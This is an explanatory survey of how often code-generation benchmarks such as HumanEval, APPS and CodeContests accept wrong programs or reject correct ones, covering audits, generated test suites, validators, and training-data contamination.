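Li and colleagues checked the tests of APPS, HumanEval and two versions of CodeContests by hand. For each dataset, they randomly picked 50 problems where a small AlphaCode model, with about a billion parameters, had written a program that passed the tests, and read one passing program per problem. They noted which programs were wrong and which were correct but exceeded the problem's time or memory limits. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

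| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong | Correct but too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 15 of 50 (30%) | not assessed |
| CodeContests before extra tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 31 of 50 (62%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| CodeContests as released | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 2 of 50 (4%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

They did not look for slow programs in HumanEval because most of its tasks have no time limit.

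These figures are rough because each row covers only 50 programs. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 13% for the released CodeContests, 19% to 44% for HumanEval and 46% to 72% for APPS. The audit shows that the released CodeContests had much better tests, but the sample is too small to determine whether its error share was 2% or 10%.

These error shares depend on the model as well as the tests. The audited model was weak and had up to a million attempts at each problem, both of which raise the error share. Li and colleagues pointed out that HumanEval and APPS had easier problems and fewer samples, which should have lowered their error shares. The comparison therefore probably understates how much better the CodeContests tests were.

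APPS has almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, yet its error share was twice as high. Li and colleagues wrote that the average number of tests can mislead because some problems have far fewer and some tests cover similar cases. APPS problems are also harder, and the formula gives a higher error share when fewer programs are correct.

Adding the generated tests and filtering the validation and test problems reduced the error share on CodeContests from 62% to 4%. The filter kept only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different outputs among them, so a program that always prints YES can't pass.

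The tests still often missed slow programs. Of the 50 passing programs, 23 were wrong or too slow, and almost all of these would have failed in a real contest. Codeforces cuts off the display of tests longer than about 400 characters, so the team could not collect the long inputs that contests use to rule out slow programs. The missing inputs don't affect AlphaCode's results in simulated Codeforces contests, where the site's own judge ran the programs.

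Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) published their markings for HumanEval and APPS in *AlphaCode data materials*, so others can recheck the 30% and 60% figures. The release lists no markings for CodeContests.

### HumanEval with 80 times more tests

Reading programs by hand is slow, and a reader can miss a fault. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* used more tests instead. Its tool, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764. (Four tasks each have over 100 random checks, and without those checks the original average is 7.3.) The team wrote new reference solutions for all 164 tasks to determine the correct outputs, then scored 26 models on both the original and expanded test suites.

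HumanEval+ keeps the original tests, so if we assume it is always right, we can calculate both error rates from the scores on the two suites. The table shows these rates for seven models that made one attempt per task at temperature zero.

| Model | Passed HumanEval | Passed HumanEval+ | Error share | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% | 27% |
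| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 12% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 6% | 13% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 14% | 7% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 19% | 8% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 23% | 4% |

GPT-4, for example, passed the HumanEval tests on 145 tasks and the HumanEval+ tests on 125. The 20 programs that passed the old tests but failed the new ones are 14% of the 145 that passed the old tests and 51% of the 39 that failed the new ones.

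The paper's headline figures are relative falls, not percentage points. The largest fall for a single attempt was 23.1%, when InCoder went from passing 26 tasks to passing 20. The largest fall in pass@100 was 28.9%, which fits the argument that repeated attempts add wrong passes.

The new tests also changed the order of some models. ChatGPT solved three more tasks than Phind-CodeLlama on HumanEval, but six fewer on HumanEval+. The order changed because HumanEval accepted 27% of ChatGPT's wrong programs but only 13% of Phind-CodeLlama's. If tests accept the same share of wrong programs and reject the same share of correct ones for both models, their errors multiply the gap between the scores by 1 − a − b but can't reverse the models' true order.

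The paper reports other changes in ranking, but these depend on very few tasks. WizardCoder-CodeLlama went from a tie with ChatGPT to a lead of two tasks. SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, went from two tasks behind InCoder 6.7B to one ahead. Differences this small could easily reverse on another set of 164 tasks.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a smaller suite averaging 16 tests per task, close to its 76.2% on the full suite. The score depended on how the tests were chosen. Tests selected only to run every branch of the reference solution, about 11 per task, lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 86.0%. Tests selected because they had caught other models' wrong programs, about 14 per task, lowered it to 78.7%.

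A program can fail HumanEval+ by running too slowly, without giving a wrong answer. EvalPlus limits each test to four times the reference solution's running time or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer. Most HumanEval docstrings don't mention speed, so whether a slow program is wrong depends on what counts as the specification.

### Why neither rate carries over to other models

In the table, HumanEval accepted 4% of InCoder's wrong programs and 51% of GPT-4's, whereas the earlier calculation assumed a rate (a) of 0.05 for every model. At InCoder's rate, HumanEval would have accepted about 2 of GPT-4's 39 wrong programs instead of 20, and GPT-4's error share would have been about 1% instead of 14%.

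This is probably because the two models make different kinds of mistakes. A weak model's wrong program often fails on almost any input, so a few tests will catch it, while a strong model's may fail only on an empty list or a negative number. Better models write fewer wrong programs, but the tests miss a larger share of them, so the error share falls much more slowly than it would if the acceptance rate were constant.

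In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the same question by drawing at least 200 programs per task from each model, keeping those that passed HumanEval's own tests and running them on HumanEval+. They did the same for MBPP with 50 programs per task. They then estimated how often a model would be right if it could keep trying until a program passed.

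Weaker models had clearly higher error shares, and the relationship was nearly linear across the Llama 3.1, Command and GPT-4o models. Some weak models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited tries. This pattern is stronger than the one in the EvalPlus table, partly because the measure weights every task equally, so a hard task that a weak model passes once in 200 attempts counts as much as an easy one. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

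Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of passing programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts. A model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, and a program that passes on the remaining tasks is more likely to be wrong. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted.

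Evidence from newer models is mixed. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, found that every model it tested, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower as the number of tests increased. Extra tests can never raise a score, so the direction of the change proves little. But the drop shows that the smaller test suites had accepted programs from strong models that the added tests rejected.

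Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, took programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's hidden tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own larger test suites. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones, an increase that the formula predicts. They also found that tests generated by language models miss a much larger share of the faults in human-written programs than in model-written ones, so the acceptance rate depends on whether a person or a model wrote the program, as well as on the tests.

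*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports much lower rates of wrong programs passing the tests for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to fix bugs that a language model had inserted into programs. Programmers with more than five years of Python experience checked 100 repaired programs that had passed the tests and found none that were wrong. The team also submitted to LeetCode 216 repaired programs that had passed but differed from the original, and 4 (1.85%) were rejected.

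By the rule of three, zero errors in 100 is compatible with a true error share of up to about 3%, so the two checks agree. They don't contradict Ma and colleagues' result because the tasks were different. The debugging benchmark paper suggests that a repair starts from an almost correct program, so the tests only need to catch a small deviation. On average, the four rejected programs had been rewritten more heavily than the accepted ones.

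Current models solve almost every HumanEval problem. The most recent figure for the extended suites comes from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (November 2026), in which models wrote solutions to 540 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and could see the original tests. About 10% of the solutions failed the hidden extra tests.

### Defects in the reference solutions

EvalPlus compares each program's output with that of a reference solution, so the team first had to check the references. They wrote their own solution to each task, ran both on the new inputs and examined where the outputs differed. They found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, including a date checker that rejects 31 December. Five failed on special cases such as an empty list or string, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

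All 18 defective solutions had gone unnoticed alongside HumanEval's tests, so they provide a small measurement of how often human programmers make mistakes. OpenAI staff wrote HumanEval's reference solutions knowing what the tasks were meant to require, and about one in nine was still defective. GPT-4 got about one in seven of the same tasks wrong.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a later audit, reports that 17 of the 164 HumanEval reference solutions and 8 of the 91 MBPP reference solutions it examined fail stronger tests. The audit also confirmed a defect in the reference solution for HumanEval task 141, although that solution had passed the audit's label check.

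These mistakes have spread because researchers reuse the solutions as examples of correct code. The eight faulty MBPP solutions appear 46 times in a data set for testing whether language models can review code. A model that reports the fault in one of them loses a point.

New reference solutions can still fail the extended suites. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* had to drop two of its original 542 tasks, HumanEval's task 32 and MBPP's task 590, because their reference solutions did so. It's unclear whether the fault lies in the solutions, the tests or the software that ran them. Whichever it is, the suite can't be trusted to recognise a correct program for those two tasks.

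### Correct programs that fail

Many problems have more than one right answer. Suppose a problem asks for any two positive whole numbers that add up to 10, and the stored output is "3 7". A program that prints "4 6" is correct but fails, because the judge compares its output with the stored one instead of adding up the numbers.

Li and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the validation problems in CodeContests allow more than one correct output for the same test. They counted a problem if correct human solutions gave at least five different outputs for one test, or if each of two outputs came from several human solutions. They then accepted only the most common human output, and acknowledged that this could underestimate AlphaCode's performance. They also considered accepting any output that a human solution had produced, but this significantly increased wrong acceptances while reducing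 wrong rejections.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a paper on repeated sampling, reports a check of the 122 problems in the CodeContests test set that come with Python 3 solutions marked as correct. For 35 of these problems (29%), at least one of those solutions failed the problem's tests. The share of correct solutions that the tests reject could be lower, since most correct solutions to an affected problem might still pass.

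Some failures came from problems with several valid outputs, and others from invalid inputs. The random changes used to create most of the tests can turn a number into zero when the problem allows only positive numbers. A correct program may do anything on such an input, including crash, so even if 30 solutions gave the same output, a 31st correct solution can give a different one.

Benchmark designers have ways to avoid both kinds of error. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) used keywords in the problem statements to find and remove problems with more than one correct answer. EvalPlus discards generated inputs that violate a task's precondition.

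Ambiguous task descriptions are harder to deal with. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of HumanEval's task 149, where some programs failed the extended tests because they raised an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list. HumanEval's descriptions often leave such cases undefined. If the description of task 149 allows either behavior, the tests failed programs that met the specification.

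Both error rates are uncertain because they depend on knowing which programs are correct. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found that a task's text often doesn't determine what the hidden tests require, so it does not treat passing HumanEval+ or MBPP+ as correctness in the ordinary sense. The same problem affects the EvalPlus table, where some of the programs counted as wrong may only implement a different reading of the task.

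Tests can also contain plain mistakes. *DevIntent* (2026) presents new tests for 49 tasks from HumanEval+ to see whether models respect requirements that the prompt leaves out. Its team found faults in the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks and corrected them before using the benchmark. Nine had problems such as expecting a list where the function returned a tuple, or testing a requirement that the prompt was supposed to hide. The team found the other two by running the reference solutions. One test had the wrong median for a list of numbers, and the other made a contradictory demand about empty substrings.

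Tests of scientific code can reject correct solutions for other reasons. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) describes a problem-by-problem audit of a scientific programming benchmark. The auditors found expected answers that were wrong or that no one could reproduce, and tolerances so tight that a valid calculation could fall outside them. Some answers depended on a random number generator or on a convention that the task never stated. The auditors concluded that these defects had made models look less capable than they were.

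### Which way the errors push a score

Subtracting p from the formula for s gives the size of the distortion:

s − p = a(1 − p) − bp.

Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out when the share of programs that are correct is a/(a + b), where a is the share of incorrect programs the tests accept and b is the share of correct programs they reject. Tests overstate a model's accuracy below that point, because wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections, and understate it above. If a and b are both 5%, the errors cancel out when half the programs are correct.

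On HumanEval, the tests' errors raise almost every score. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 2 of the 164 tasks, so the tests wrongly rejected at most about 1.2% of its programs. But they accepted 51% of GPT-4's wrong programs. At these rates, any model that truly solves fewer than about 98% of the tasks would get too high a score. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different models.

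On MBPP, by contrast, vague or faulty tasks seem to have lowered the largest model's score more than weak tests raised it, at least in 2021. The model scored 63% before Austin and colleagues cleaned up 100 tasks, and the clean-up added 16 percentage points. They expected its solutions to 12% of the problems it had solved to fail harder tests, which comes to only about 8 points of the original score.

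Whether CodeContests scores are too high or too low depends on which test errors one counts. Scores rise when the tests pass programs that should have failed for being too slow, and fall when problems have several valid outputs or the tests include illegal inputs.

The effect of wrong verdicts on a score also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that half of a model's programs for a task are correct, and that the tests reject 30% of the correct ones and accept no wrong ones. Its pass@1 is 0.35 instead of 0.50, but its pass@10 is 0.99, close to the true 0.999. With enough attempts, some correct program will happen to print the output that the tests expect, which *Large Language Monkeys* compares to rolling dice. Extra attempts make wrong rejections matter less, but they also give wrong programs more chances to pass, so pass@100 is more likely than pass@1 to be too high. If a task's tests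 reject every correct program, though, more attempts can raise the score only by producing a wrong program that passes.

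## Stronger test suites and where they stop

Benchmark builders who want fewer wrong verdicts usually add tests. They generate new inputs, discard the invalid ones, determine the correct output for each remaining input, and measure how many wrong programs the new suite catches. A mistake at any of these steps can make the larger suite less accurate than the old one.

### Generating inputs

The simplest methods change existing inputs at random, as AlphaCode and EvalPlus did, or ask a language model to write new ones. Inputs that a model writes itself tend to be small, since no model can output a graph with a million nodes. Newer systems instead have the model write a generator, a program that prints inputs of any size.

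Large random inputs are still not enough for some problems. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must add up the distances from every node of a tree to the root. A naive program walks from each node to the root, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. A random tree with 100,000 nodes is only a few dozen levels deep, so the naive program finishes after a few million steps. If the tree is a single chain, the same program needs about five billion steps and exceeds the time limit. A generator will hardly ever produce a chain unless its author was thinking about slow solutions.

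The HardTests test suite combines several kinds of input. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, then writes a generator that produces 20 random inputs within the problem's stated limits. If a problem has only a few possible answers, such as Yes and No, GPT-4o writes a separate generator for each answer. It also describes some flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail.

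He and colleagues tested these parts on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. On the hardest problems, only 8% of the programs that passed the directly written inputs were correct. Adding the random inputs raised this to 48%, and the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 56%. Much of the gain probably comes from catching slow programs, which made up 30% of the incorrect programs from the study's three models.

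AutoCode (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also lists every possible small input where the problem allows it. It adds large random inputs, extreme values that cause numbers to overflow, and inputs built to slow programs down.

Testers can also design an input to break one particular program. Codeforces lets contestants do this to each other's submissions, which it calls "hacking", and deducts points for failed attempts. *Codehacks* (2025) collects 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems, all against submissions that had already passed the predefined tests.

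### Checking that inputs are legal

Some of the generated tests in CodeContests fail correct programs because the problem does not allow the test's input. To prevent this, builders use a validator, a program that checks an input against the limits in the problem statement. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% were legal. It also ran the CodeContests suites on human submissions to 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, mainly because the inputs were illegal or the problem had several right answers.

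Their replacement, CodeContests+, uses two agents, which are language models that can run code and respond to the results. One writes a generator for test inputs, and the other writes a validator to check them. The validator's error messages go back to the first agent, which revises the generator until every input passes. The validator must also accept the sample inputs in the problem statement, and this check exposes validators that are too strict. But a validator that overlooks a constraint still passes, and Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to detect that.

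AutoCode has a model write 40 trial inputs, 10 legal and 30 that narrowly break a rule. The model then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most trial inputs correctly. Because the same model writes both the trial inputs and the validators, its misreading of a constraint could still go undetected.

### Finding the right outputs

Most of these systems get the expected outputs by running human-written solutions that an online judge accepted. He et al. run up to eight such solutions per problem and keep the outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

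Problems with several right answers also need a checker, a program that tests whether an output is acceptable. One such problem is to order tasks so that each comes after the ones it depends on. With n tasks there can be as many as n! valid orders, too many to store, but a checker can easily test whether a given order is valid. He and colleagues needed a special checker for 25.4% of their problems, which is close to Li and colleagues' estimate for CodeContests.

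### Measuring a suite

The most direct way to measure a test suite is to run it on programs known to be right or wrong. Wang and colleagues did this with 1.72 million human submissions that had verdicts from the original contest sites. The smallest version of CodeContests+ has about 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as CodeContests, but it gave accurate verdicts on over 80% more problems.

Builders without such a collection use indirect measures, each of which can miss certain faults. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give an example in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*. Given the length of a street and the positions of its lamps, a program must find the smallest radius of light that covers the whole street. The answer is the largest of three numbers: the distance from the start of the street to the first lamp, half the widest gap between neighbouring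 lamps, and the distance from the last lamp to the end. A model's program left out the first number and still passed all the public tests. For a street of length 10 with lamps at 8 and 9, it returns 1 instead of 8.

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, usually measured on the reference solution. A suite with full coverage can still miss a fault. In the lamp problem, one test with lamps at 2 and 8 can run every line of a correct solution, but the flawed program also returns the right answer, 3. High coverage is also too easy to achieve to distinguish good test writers. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, point out that a model with 6.7 billion parameters scored over 90% on an earlier benchmark that measured coverage.

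Mutation testing plants small faults in a correct program and checks whether each faulty version, called a mutant, fails at least one test. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants that fail. If a mutant of the lamp solution omits the distance to the first lamp, the test with lamps at 2 and 8 does not catch it, so the builder knows a test is missing. But small edits may not resemble real mistakes, such as choosing the wrong algorithm. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. For example, replacing ">" with "≥" where a program updates a maximum does not change the result. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no algorithm can always recognise such mutants.

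Language models write tests about as well as people do, measured by the share of mutants the tests catch. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), suites written by language models caught between 90.2% and 96.2% of mutants, while human suites caught 88.3%. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) seeks mutants that are harder to catch by asking a model for versions of HumanEval and MBPP solutions that pass the original tests but fail the extended ones.

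How well coverage and mutation scores predict the detection of real bugs depends on whether the test writer starts from correct or buggy code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, both scores were useful for comparing models. When they saw the buggy code, coverage was unreliable, and mutation testing could not be used because it requires tests that pass on the original program, while tests that expose the bug fail on it. The first case therefore applies to a benchmark builder who writes tests from a reference solution only if that solution is correct. In HumanEval, 18 of the 164 reference solutions were incorrect.

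Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Verdict* that a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. The method also misses any mistake that both programs share, which is a real risk when the same model wrote both. In Tang and colleagues' trials, one system's attempts at the lamp problem frequently left out the same distance.

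Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that the output for each has a stated property. For the lamp problem, the property could be that every point on the street is within the returned radius of a lamp. The flawed program fails this check when the lamps are at 8 and 9. But a program that always returns the length of the street passes, even though a smaller radius is usually enough.

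A related method, metamorphic testing, compares a program's outputs on related inputs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) recommends it when nobody knows the exact answers. For example, mirroring the street should not change the radius. The flawed program returns 1 for lamps at 8 and 9 but 8 for lamps at 1 and 2, so at least one answer must be wrong. A program that ignored both ends of the street would still pass, because it would return 0.5 both times.

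### How accurate the new suites are

Zhou and colleagues compared five test suites on the same 7,538 problems, using 195,988 human submissions, half of which were correct. One of the suites comes from TACO, a dataset of contest problems for which a language model wrote the test inputs directly.

| Suite | How it gets its inputs | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
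| CodeContests | Random changes to existing inputs | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | Generators, with a validator | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | A model writes them directly | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | Direct writing and generators, with a validator | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | Small, random, extreme and slow cases, with the best of three validators | 3.7% | 14.1% |

CodeContests accepts fewer wrong programs than three of the newer suites, but its illegal inputs make it reject right and wrong programs alike. A fairer measure is 1 − a − b, where a and b are a suite's rates of accepting wrong programs and rejecting right ones. If these rates are the same for two models, the measured gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by this number. A perfect suite would score 1, while AutoCode scores 0.82, CodeContests+, TACO and HardTests about 0.6, and CodeContests 0.46.

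These rates vary greatly between studies. He and colleagues also ran human submissions for 800 Codeforces problems, and HardTests rejected 7.0% of the correct ones while CodeContests rejected 13.7%. Zhou and colleagues reported 25.8% and 46.3% for the same two suites. The studies used different problems and different software to run the programs, and He and colleagues gave each difficulty level equal weight. In each paper, the team's own suite did best on most measures.

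AutoCode did much better on a second set of 720 recent Codeforces problems, where it accepted 1.3% of wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of correct ones. But these submissions came from language models instead of people, and GPT-5 wrote the tests instead of the older o3, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from better tests.

CodeContests+ also had gaps. *CodeHacker* (2026), which describes a system that writes inputs designed to break individual submissions, identified about 6,000 submissions on which the tests' verdict conflicted with the recorded one. Expert programmers examined 600 of the system's inputs and found that each was legal and broke the submission it targeted.

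TestCase-Eval, by Yang and colleagues, scores models on how well they write tests. It has 500 Codeforces problems, each with 200 wrong human submissions. In the first task, a model sees only the problem and writes a set of test inputs. With 20 inputs per problem, the best model, Qwen3-32B, caught 95.7% of the wrong submissions. Two expert programmers who tried 20 of the problems caught 97.2%. In the second task, the model reads one wrong program and writes a single input to make it fail. Qwen3-32B succeeded 43.8% of the time and the experts 93.3%. TestCase-Eval does not measure how often tests reject correct programs, because all its submissions are wrong.

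Models have since become better at finding inputs that break wrong programs. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues tested several models on 1,046 wrong programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests before a user found an input that broke them. The best model broke 77.0% of the programs but failed to break the other 23%, even though it could read their code. This result is not directly comparable with the TestCase-Eval result because the programs were different.

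*OJBench* uses official tests from major contests, about 32 per problem, instead of generated ones. Every model's score on it fell as the builders added tests. Official suites can have gaps too, but most of the studies above treat official verdicts as the truth, so their error rates don't count wrong programs that pass the full official suite.

### The AtCoder audit

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (August 2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues looked for such programs on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They chose 106 medium-difficulty problems that have only one correct output for each input. For each problem, they took the first 200 accepted C++ submissions, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 20,375 programs by human contestants.

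Five coding agents then wrote up to 50 inputs per problem. Each agent saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution, not the official tests or the submissions under audit, so it could not target a particular submission.

A failure counted only after several checks:

1. Eight accepted human solutions, including the one that the agent had seen, ran on the same input. Their majority output became the expected output.
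2. A validator had to accept the input. A language model had written the validator from the problem statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would judge, and the team used it only if it accepted every official input.
3. The program had to fail again when the team re-ran it.
4. If the expected output was in dispute, a brute-force program decided. Such programs try every possibility, so they are slow but simple.

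OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, initially found failing inputs for 746 programs that had not given a wrong answer or crashed on the official tests. The team removed 10 that the official tests had caught for being too slow and 7 whose failures did not repeat, which left 729. They then ran up to 80 more accepted submissions on each failing input. For 125 of the 729 programs, most of this larger group produced the same output as the program rather than that of the eight reference solutions, so the team stopped counting those programs as wrong. All but two of the 125 came from a single problem, where running all 200 sampled submissions confirmed that the reference solutions' output was in the minority. The output of another 15 programs differed from the expected output only by rounding.

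This left 589 wrong programs, 2.9% of the sample, across 74 of the 106 problems. Of these programs, 545 give a wrong answer and 44 crash. As a further check, a language model wrote new solutions without seeing the expected outputs, and none of them contradicted the final list.

Some of the faults show up on tiny inputs. One program that looks for repeated text returns 0 instead of 1 for the string "aa". Another prints 3 instead of 2 for the input 3. Testing every very small input would have caught both.

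The other four agents, judged in the same way, each exposed between 514 and 597 wrong programs. All five together exposed 906, or 4.4% of the sample. The team dropped another 1,094 submissions because every input that broke them was illegal, so without the validators the total would have more than doubled. None of Codex's 589 programs was among those dropped. The 906 is a minimum, partly because the team did not look for legal inputs that might break the 1,094. One author examined 203 of the 906 by hand and overturned none.

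The official suites still did slightly better on mistakes they were already known to catch. Among 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6%, the agents' tests between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random inputs 82.7%. The official figure is below 100% mainly because the team did not count programs that failed only because they were too slow. Codex's tests missed 1,136 submissions that the official tests caught. The two kinds of suite find partly different faults, so a judge that used both would catch more than either alone.

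### What still gets through

Generated tests can be wrong, especially if a model writes the expected output as well as the input. Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write both and compared its expected outputs with those of reference solutions. The outputs matched in 75.6% of 1,039 tests on APPS problems and 70.8% of 541 tests on CodeContests problems. When the team required repaired programs to pass these tests, the average share of problems solved fell from 34.7% to 31.1%, so they used the tests only as hints. Larger models would presumably make fewer mistakes.

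Running accepted solutions avoids most of these errors, but the solutions may share a mistake. With one reference solution instead of eight, the AtCoder audit would have confirmed errors in only 92.5% of the 589 wrong programs, while three would have been enough to confirm them all. But the eight references were also wrong on the problem that produced 123 false reports of errors. Voting fails when most of the programs are based on the same misreading of the problem. In a second experiment, on Codeforces problems, Xie and colleagues found 15 inputs on which more of the language models' programs agreed on a wrong answer than gave the right one. If all the accepted human solutions to a problem share a mistake, only a separate check, such as a brute-force program, could reveal it, and that program may be based on a misreading too.

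Some wrong programs also go undetected because no tester thought of an input that would expose them. The overlap between the agents in the AtCoder audit gives a rough idea of how many. Codex exposed 589 of the 906 programs, and the other four agents together exposed 776, including 459 (78%) of Codex's 589. If those four also found 78% of all the wrong programs in the sample, the total is about 996, and about 90 remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, because different agents tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones.

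Each additional test input helps less, but how quickly the benefit shrinks depends on how testers choose the inputs. On 24 problems from TestCase-Eval, Xie and colleagues compared an agent's inputs with random ones. The first random input caught 65% of the wrong programs that all 20 random inputs caught together. From the sixth input on, each additional random input caught another 0.4% of the wrong programs, compared with 2.6% for each additional input from the agent.

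The second experiment also shows that it is hard to count the wrong programs that tests miss. On 41 Codeforces problems from after the agent's training data ended, 50 inputs written by the agent caught 95.2% of 63 wrong programs written by language models. The CodeContests+ method caught 80.9% and the original CodeContests method 50.5%. But the 63 include only programs that at least one of the methods caught. Any wrong program that passed every method's tests was not counted, so the agent's true rate may be lower than 95.2%.

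### Whether the remainder matters for ranking models

Defenders of test scores can reply that ranking models doesn't require every verdict to be right. If a suite accepts 1.3% of wrong programs and rejects 1.2% of right ones, as AutoCode did on recent problems, it shrinks a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models to 9.75. The errors were concentrated in a few problems. On 85.6% of the problems, all 33 of AutoCode's verdicts matched the official ones, and a benchmark builder could drop the problems with the most disagreements.

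The calculation assumes that the suite errs at the same rate for every model, which was not true of HumanEval. But with a strong suite, the differences may be too small to matter. Suppose two models each solve half the problems, and the suite accepts none of the first model's wrong programs but 3% of the second's. The second model then scores 1.5 points higher, which is too little to reverse a true gap of 5 points.

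The reply is much weaker when both models are nearly perfect. Suppose one truly solves 97% of the tasks and the other 98%. If the tests accept 60% of the first model's wrong programs and 10% of the second's, the models score 98.8% and 98.2%, and the weaker one ranks first. The rates at which HumanEval's tests accepted wrong programs from GPT-4 and InCoder differed by almost as much.

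## From a pass rate to a claim about coding ability

Suppose every verdict in a benchmark were right, so that a score of 90% on HumanEval meant that 90% of the model's programs were correct. The score would still describe only 164 short Python tasks. People quote it to support a broader claim, that the model can write the programs its users will ask for. That claim follows only if four more premises hold:

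- The model did not reproduce the answers from its training data.
- The programs do the task and don't merely satisfy the tests.
- The tasks resemble the work that people want done.
- The tests check what users need from the code.

### Answers in the training data

HumanEval's tasks, tests and reference solutions have been public since 2021, and developers train models on much of what is public. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) describes three ways a benchmark can influence a model. The benchmark's text may be in the training data directly, or it may enter through synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another language model. Developers may also train several versions of a model and release the one that scores best on the benchmark.

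Choosing the highest-scoring version raises the reported score even if no benchmark data has leaked. Suppose ten versions each have the same 70% chance of solving any HumanEval task. Their scores will scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, and the highest of the ten will average about 75.5%.

*Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) searched training data for programs similar to the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP. Models did much better on tasks when the data contained similar solutions, and problem difficulty and length did not explain the difference. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) examined 83 software engineering benchmarks and found that APPS was among the ten with the most leakage. Some of the overlapping data came from 36 public repositories with "leetcode" in their names, where programmers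 keep their answers to practice problems.

More direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested whether base models would write out benchmark tasks unaided. In one example, a model given HumanEval's task 66 went on to produce tasks 67 to 70 in order. A task counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its function signature, docstring and whole reference solution. By this standard, MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8% of HumanEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%.

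How much a leak inflates a score depends on how many of the leaked tasks the model would have solved anyway. Let L be the leaked share of the benchmark and q the model's success rate on tasks it has not seen. If it passes every leaked task, its score is

L + (1 − L)q.

With q = 0.5, a leak of 9.1% raises the score from 50% to about 55%, and a leak of 73.8% raises it to 87%. These are upper estimates, since a model that can recite a solution in one experiment may still write its own in an ordinary evaluation.

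HumanEval+ provides a partial check for copied solutions. Because 18 of the 164 original reference solutions are defective, a model that copied them all would score about 89% on the extended tests. A model that scores higher must have done something other than copy the originals, though it could have copied the corrected solutions, which are also public.

### Problems newer than the training data

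LiveCodeBench deals with leaks by recording when each problem first appeared in a contest. Jain and colleagues collected 612 problems published between May 2023 and August 2024 on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The dates let them score a model on just the problems that appeared after its training data ended, and compare that score with its score on older ones.

Several models did much worse on newer LeetCode problems. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. Codestral's score on the whole benchmark fell from 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. Other models, including GPT-4 Turbo, had no significant drop.

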